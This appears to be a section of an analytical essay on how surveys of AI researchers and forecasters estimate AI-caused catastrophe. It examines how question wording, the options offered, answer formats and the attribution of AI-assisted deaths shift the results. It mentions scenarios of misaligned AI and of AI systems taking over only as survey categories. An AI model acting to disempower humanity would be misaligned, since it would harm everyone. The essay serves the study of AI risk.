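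The median expert in LEAP expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is a rough estimate of the AI-assisted part, and many forecasters thought AI-enabled deception would be a main cause. The difference could also include losses unrelated to criminals' use of AI, for example if rapid progress made people richer and moved more of their money online.

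The same method can be tried on forecasts of deaths. Under rapid progress, the experts' median forecasts for 2100 were 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one from AI, which leaves about 5% for other causes. Under slow progress, the figure for AI was 2%, roughly 30% of the total, which implies a total near 7% and also leaves about 5% for other causes. If experts had put many AI-assisted wars and pandemics outside the AI category, the remainder should have been larger under rapid progress. They may have counted most such cases under AI, or expected AI to prevent about as many other catastrophes as it assisted. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between two medians may not match the median forecast for other causes.

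### Why the forecasts don't form one ranking

| Forecast | Outcome | Period | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 debate | Extinction or a million-year collapse | By 2100 | Catastrophe is due to AI |
| LEAP, catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | AI directly causes it |
| LEAP, smaller event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | AI drives the event |
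| Biological risk | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | None required |

The 0.3% risk of a human-caused epidemic can't be compared directly with the 5% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, because the first figure covers one year and the second about 75. If the epidemic risk stayed at 0.3% a year from 2028 to the end of 2100, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 20% (1 − 0.997^73). At 1.5% a year it would be 67%. Both results are far above 5%, but the epidemic threshold is 100,000 deaths, while the AI threshold is more than 800 million. No simple conversion corrects for this difference, because nobody knows how many smaller epidemics would turn into civilisation-threatening ones. The respondents also came from different fields, as the AI and nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament did.

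Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter predictions, have similar problems. In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, cited a Metaculus estimate of about 0.5% for a biological catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people a year. Samotsvety noted that the catastrophe needn't involve weapons. The estimate could therefore include natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and attacks, with or without AI, so it can't be used to separate AI-caused from AI-assisted deaths. One Samotsvety forecaster, commenting on the group's estimates for war, was also unsure whether to count wars caused by AI under war or under AI.

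Some critics would reject a ranking even if every forecast used the same outcome and date. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI don't come from any validated model and make vague intuitions look precise. It doesn't object to forecasting in general, and one of its two authors advises LEAP. By the essay's standard, LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses are more useful than its forecasts for 2100, because people can check the cybercrime forecasts against FBI reports within a few years and learn whose judgement to trust.

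The newest project from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the Automated AI Risk Outlook, uses a more uniform set of questions but takes its forecasts from AI models. Launched in September 2026, it asks four leading models about cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, and counts deaths, illness and economic damage towards each threshold. FRI reports that the models' median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, three times the LEAP experts' 2%, and that individual models range from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, which is some reason to take the models seriously on short-term questions. However, their forecasts are not expert opinion, and the models learned from text that includes much of what experts have written about these risks.

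## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In 2022 and 2023, machine-learning researchers gave an AI disaster a higher probability when the question gave people's inability to control AI as the cause than when it named no cause. These estimates are inconsistent, because a disaster with one specific cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. The options on a list and the format of the answer can also shift estimates, sometimes enough to change which risk ranks first.

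### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts' three extinction questions all begin "What probability do you put on" and describe the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and whether they set a deadline. The October 2023 results below come from the two versions of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

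| Cause named | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Each respondent answered only one of the three questions, chosen at random. The 2022 survey had no version with a deadline, but its results for the other two were similar. Answers to the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7% (149 people), and answers to the loss-of-control question had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5% (162 people).

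In December 2024, answers to the general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio. It reports the other two questions only in results pooled across all three versions. The 1,489 pooled answers had a mean of 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median for the general question doubled in 14 months, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question already answered 10% or more, and a few more such answers would have raised the median to 10%. Across the three 2023 questions combined, the mean was 16.6% and about 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Using these combined figures, the mean rose by less than two percentage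 points between the surveys, and the share answering 10% or more rose by four or five.

### Why a narrower question should not get a higher answer

Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the first can't be more likely than the second. If one researcher gave 10% to the first and 5% to the second, her answers would contradict each other.

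No respondent gave loss of control a higher probability than the general question, because nobody answered both. But random assignment makes the two groups alike except by luck, so their answers can still be compared. If every researcher would have given loss of control a probability no higher than their general answer, the loss-of-control group should not have had the higher mean. In 2023 its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The margin of error is about 2.3 points, by a rough calculation from the published spread of answers, and the 2022 difference went the same way, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

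Some researchers must therefore give a higher number to the narrower question than they would to the broader one. The results don't show how many. Everyone might answer about three points higher, or one person in ten might answer 32 points higher.

The wording may have changed the answers for at least two reasons. Naming a cause may bring a story to mind, while respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of one themselves. Some may also have read the question as assuming that people will be unable to control AI. A researcher who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance that this would end in disaster, should answer 10%. If she takes the loss of control as given, she will answer 50%, the probability of disaster once control is lost.

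Either way, the risks can't be ranked by subtracting the loss-of-control mean from the general mean. If the answers had been coherent, the difference would have estimated the risk from everything else, including misuse and war. Here it is 16.2% − 19.4%, or −3.2%, which can't be a probability. "Inability to control" is also not quite the same as misalignment. A respondent could include a future in which nobody can stop criminals from using powerful AI systems, which would be misuse.

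AI Impacts uses the narrower questions to support its headline figure. It argues that if some researchers give disaster within 100 years a chance of at least 5%, and others give disaster through loss of control a chance of at least 5%, then the group as a whole must give disaster of any kind at any time a chance of at least 5%. This follows if respondents' answers are consistent. But by the same reasoning, the general median in 2023 should have been at least 10%, and it was 5%. What researchers ought to believe, given their narrower answers, may differ from what they say when asked directly.

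### Criticism of the extinction questions

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. He also complained that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems.

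Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She thought at least one survey should ask about it, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She also thought the different concerns together are a reason to be careful. She gave good reasons for asking about extinction, but didn't explain why the question should leave out the mechanism.

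Van Erven's criticism is fair for the general question, but not for the question about loss of control, which a quarter of respondents got. On the general question, one researcher may imagine a hostile AI system and another a terrorist with an engineered virus. If both answer 5%, we can tell how worried they are but not which risk worries them.

One remedy would be to ask about the cause straight after the probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that did this with 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered the general AI Impacts question and then chose the most likely primary cause from four categories. According to the paper, the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. They therefore can't replace a survey of researchers, but the same two questions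 would suit one.

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, objected to some questions that ask respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He told Scientific American that almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

Asking researchers to assume that AI will become highly capable should raise their estimates of the risk, since AI is presumably less dangerous if it never does. The results don't suggest that this happened. In one question that included the assumption, 2,704 researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question, which produced the headline figure and did not include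 the assumption. Both medians were 5%.

Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have kept their estimates for the worst one low, or some may have classed disempowerment as merely "bad". Question order could also matter. AI Impacts put the three extinction questions at the end, after respondents had spent some time thinking about what AI might do. But half of them had answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey first mentioned extinction.

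### How the list of options shapes the answer

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people divided probability among a list of possibilities. Their answers leaned towards equal shares for every option, so the probability they assigned to an event depended on how the researcher had divided up the alternatives. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. They attribute it to people starting with the same probability for each option and then adjusting too little for what they know.

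Suppose a survey asks who will win the next football World Cup and offers two options, Brazil and any other country. Splitting the probability equally gives Brazil 50%. If the survey also names five other countries, there are seven options, and an equal split gives Brazil 14%. Brazil's chances are the same in both cases, but someone who starts from an equal split and adjusts too little will give Brazil a higher probability when there are only two options.

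Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. Expertise in probability didn't eliminate it, since leading specialists in decision analysis showed it too.

The 2020 survey of safety researchers by Clarke and colleagues could be subject to this bias, because it had respondents assume an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five named scenarios and "other". Equal shares would have been 16.7% each, and each named scenario averaged between 15% and 18% among the people who rated it. Three of the five involve misaligned AI, and misalignment received a mean of 49%, compared with 50% under equal shares.

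The team could have merged the three misalignment scenarios into one and split misuse into three, such as terrorism, permanent dictatorship and a coup carried out with AI. The list would still have had six options, but under an equal split across them, misalignment's share would have fallen from half to one sixth and misuse's would have risen from one sixth to half.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | War | Other |
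|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, original list | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Equal shares, alternative list | 16.7% | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Mean answers, August 2020 | 49% | about 13% | about 13% | 25% |

Misuse and war scored about the same, so the figure of about 13% for each is half of their combined 26%. Both figures are below the 15–18% range for single scenarios, probably because respondents could skip a scenario, so the single-scenario and combined averages come from somewhat different groups of people.

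How much the alternative list would have changed the answers depends on how strongly equal shares attract people. A simple way to write this is

answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief,

where w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). If w is the same on both lists, switching lists lowers the average for misalignment by 33.3 × w percentage points and raises the average for misuse by the same amount. With a pull of 0.25, misalignment would get about 41% and misuse 21%. With a pull of 0.5, they would be nearly level at 32% and 30%, and above about 0.54 misuse would come first.

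Nobody has measured how much this survey's wording led respondents to give each scenario an equal share. The effect certainly wasn't total, because most respondents gave answers far from equal shares. For example, 89% gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The means were close together mainly because different opinions balanced out.

A partial bias is harder to rule out. A researcher who believes misuse accounts for 2% of the risk might start at 17% and stop at 8%, which looks like a firm opinion but is four times what she believes. The respondents were specialists and were supposed to skip scenarios they had hardly thought about, which should have reduced the bias. But they had little confidence in their answers, and uncertain people have less reason to move far from where they start.

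The simplest test would be to give half of a new sample the original list and the other half the alternative. If misalignment still got about half of the probability as one of six options, its lead would not be due to the list.

Partition dependence may also have affected the Delphi panel. Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk separately, so the number of misuse or misalignment categories did not affect a risk's rating, but the number of harm levels may have. An even split would have put 20% on "catastrophic", and the panel's averages for its highest-rated risks under business as usual ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%. Experts may have assigned some of that probability because "catastrophic" was one of the five levels offered.

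The averages fell to 12% or less when the experts assumed some mitigation, so the experts weren't simply dividing the probability evenly among the options. A short list of options also doesn't always produce high estimates. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 effectively had two options, catastrophe or no catastrophe. An even split would have put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, but the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%.

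### Percentages, odds and forecasts of other people's answers

The largest known effect of wording comes from an experiment with members of the public that Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. They asked college graduates in different ways how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. In one version, as AI Impacts describes it, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who got the other version. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

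A blank box for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. The "1 in X" format makes it as easy to write a billion as a thousand. But the "1 in X" version of the question also included examples, including lightning deaths, which may have lowered answers by giving people a very small number to start from. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the format and how much from the examples.

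AI Impacts doubts that the experiment undermines its survey results. It knows of no replication, and even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more accurate. If a few examples of rare events could show people that their estimates were far too high, those who have thought most about AI should give the lowest numbers. In the survey, they give similar or somewhat higher ones. AI Impacts also argues that if an answer of 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear how to interpret answers of 10% or 50%.

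These points are reasonable for machine-learning researchers, who use probabilities at work. The argument based on people who have thought a lot about AI is weaker, because worry may have led them to think about it. Nobody has yet given AI researchers the "1 in X" version of the question, so its effect on them is unknown.

The answer format could affect how risks rank even if it lowered every estimate. A respondent might put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 through misalignment and 1 in 100,000 through misuse. If she has to answer in whole percentages, she will probably write 0% or 1% for both, which hides the hundredfold difference. Whole percentages therefore work best for people who think the risks are high, and they hide how sceptics rank them.

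A percentage can also refer to something other than the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, but corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

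The share of panellists an expert expects to call progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability she gives to rapid progress. If she is sure that 23% of panellists will call progress rapid, her answer is 23%, although she may think the scenario very unlikely. Her answer is also 23% if she sees a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone agrees, and otherwise expects nobody to say so.

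### Severity threshold, deadline and cause

Changing the severity threshold or deadline should change the answer, because it changes the event being asked about. The table compares the size of these effects with the effect of naming a cause. It separates experiments that assigned questions at random from comparisons in which the same people answered two questions.

| Change to the question | Respondents | Evidence | Probability |
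|---|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control as the cause | AI researchers, 2023 | Random assignment | Mean rises from 16.2% to 19.4% |
| Adds a deadline of 100 years | AI researchers, 2023 | Random assignment | Mean falls from 16.2% to 14.4% |
| Asks about extinction instead of the death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 tournament | Same group answered both | Median falls from 12% to 3% |
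| Moves the deadline from 2100 to 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Same group answered both | Median falls from 5% to 2% |
| Excludes AI-assisted catastrophes | – | Not tested | Unknown |

The severity of the outcome a question asks about affects how forecasters rank risks, as well as the probabilities they give. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters rated nuclear weapons as more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI as more likely to cause extinction. The same group answered both questions, so differences between groups can't explain the reversal.

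Comparisons across studies are much less reliable. For several risks, the Delphi panel's estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 was over a thousand times the superforecasters' 0.01% for AI. Part of the gap must come from the panel's much lower threshold for catastrophe, but the people, the years and the format also differed, so one can't tell how much.

News reports often fail to distinguish between these thresholds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the Delphi definition correctly but says the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. The experts actually gave at least 10% to each of 18 separate risks and never estimated a total. The article also calls the study's top five risks threats to "humanity", although a financial loss alone could put a risk in the highest category.

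The AI Impacts questions combine extinction and disempowerment, but headlines in January 2024 mentioned only extinction. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents described other outcomes in their written comments. AI Impacts also suggests that the two words might bring different causes to mind. If "extinction" makes people think of engineered viruses and nuclear war, while "disempowerment" makes them think of AI systems taking over, then asking about extinction alone would favour misuse and structural risks, and adding disempowerment would favour misalignment. No survey has tested whether the wording has this effect.

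More severe wording doesn't always lower concern. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that polls on jobs differ partly because some describe worse outcomes than others. In 2023, 47% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about automation leaving most people economically powerless, the most extreme outcome the paper compares. But among the US public that year, 68% were concerned about "mass unemployment" and only 50% about "replacement of jobs", which sounds milder. Differences in pollsters and samples may have affected these results more than severity did.

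The 100-year deadline had a small effect in 2023. The mean answer was 1.8 percentage points lower with the deadline, which is within the margin of error of about 2.1. But the share of people answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, which is harder to attribute to chance. A small effect makes sense if researchers expect the danger to come this century or soon after. Shorter deadlines make much more difference. In the 2022 tournament, they reversed the superforecasters' ranking of nuclear weapons and AI as causes of extinction.

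Expectations about timing also depend on wording, which is a problem for any question with a deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey that asked half of the researchers how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. A researcher's view of whether a danger will arise in the next thirty years could therefore depend on how she has just been thinking about dates.

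Attribution is the least tested of the three. The loss-of-control question comes closest to a test because it covers fewer causes than "future AI advances", yet it produced higher answers. That result doesn't show how people would answer if they had to exclude pathogens that humans made with AI help. The published medians from the 2022 tournament and LEAP don't show this either, because both left room for different readings of such cases.

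The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 computational linguistics survey in which 36% of 327 researchers agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure can't be compared with the 47% of AI Impacts respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, because the questions differ in several ways. In the 2022 survey's wording, "decisions made by AI" excludes most misuse, "this century" sets a deadline, a nuclear war could leave billions of survivors, and "plausibly" has no number attached.

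Answers can differ more between groups than they did between wordings in the AI Impacts survey. In the 2022 tournament, everyone answered the same question about extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for nuclear and biological experts, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general existential-risk experts. The 95% interval for the AI experts was 0.49% to 10%, so the order of the three expert groups is uncertain, but superforecasters were clearly below the general existential-risk experts.

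Researchers could directly test how attributing deaths to AI affects forecasts by splitting one group of forecasters between two versions of a question. Half would estimate the chance that AI systems themselves kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The other half would use the same threshold and deadline but also count deaths from wars and pandemics that people could not have caused without AI. The difference would be the first experimental estimate of how much of the "AI risk" in these surveys is harm that people do with AI's help.
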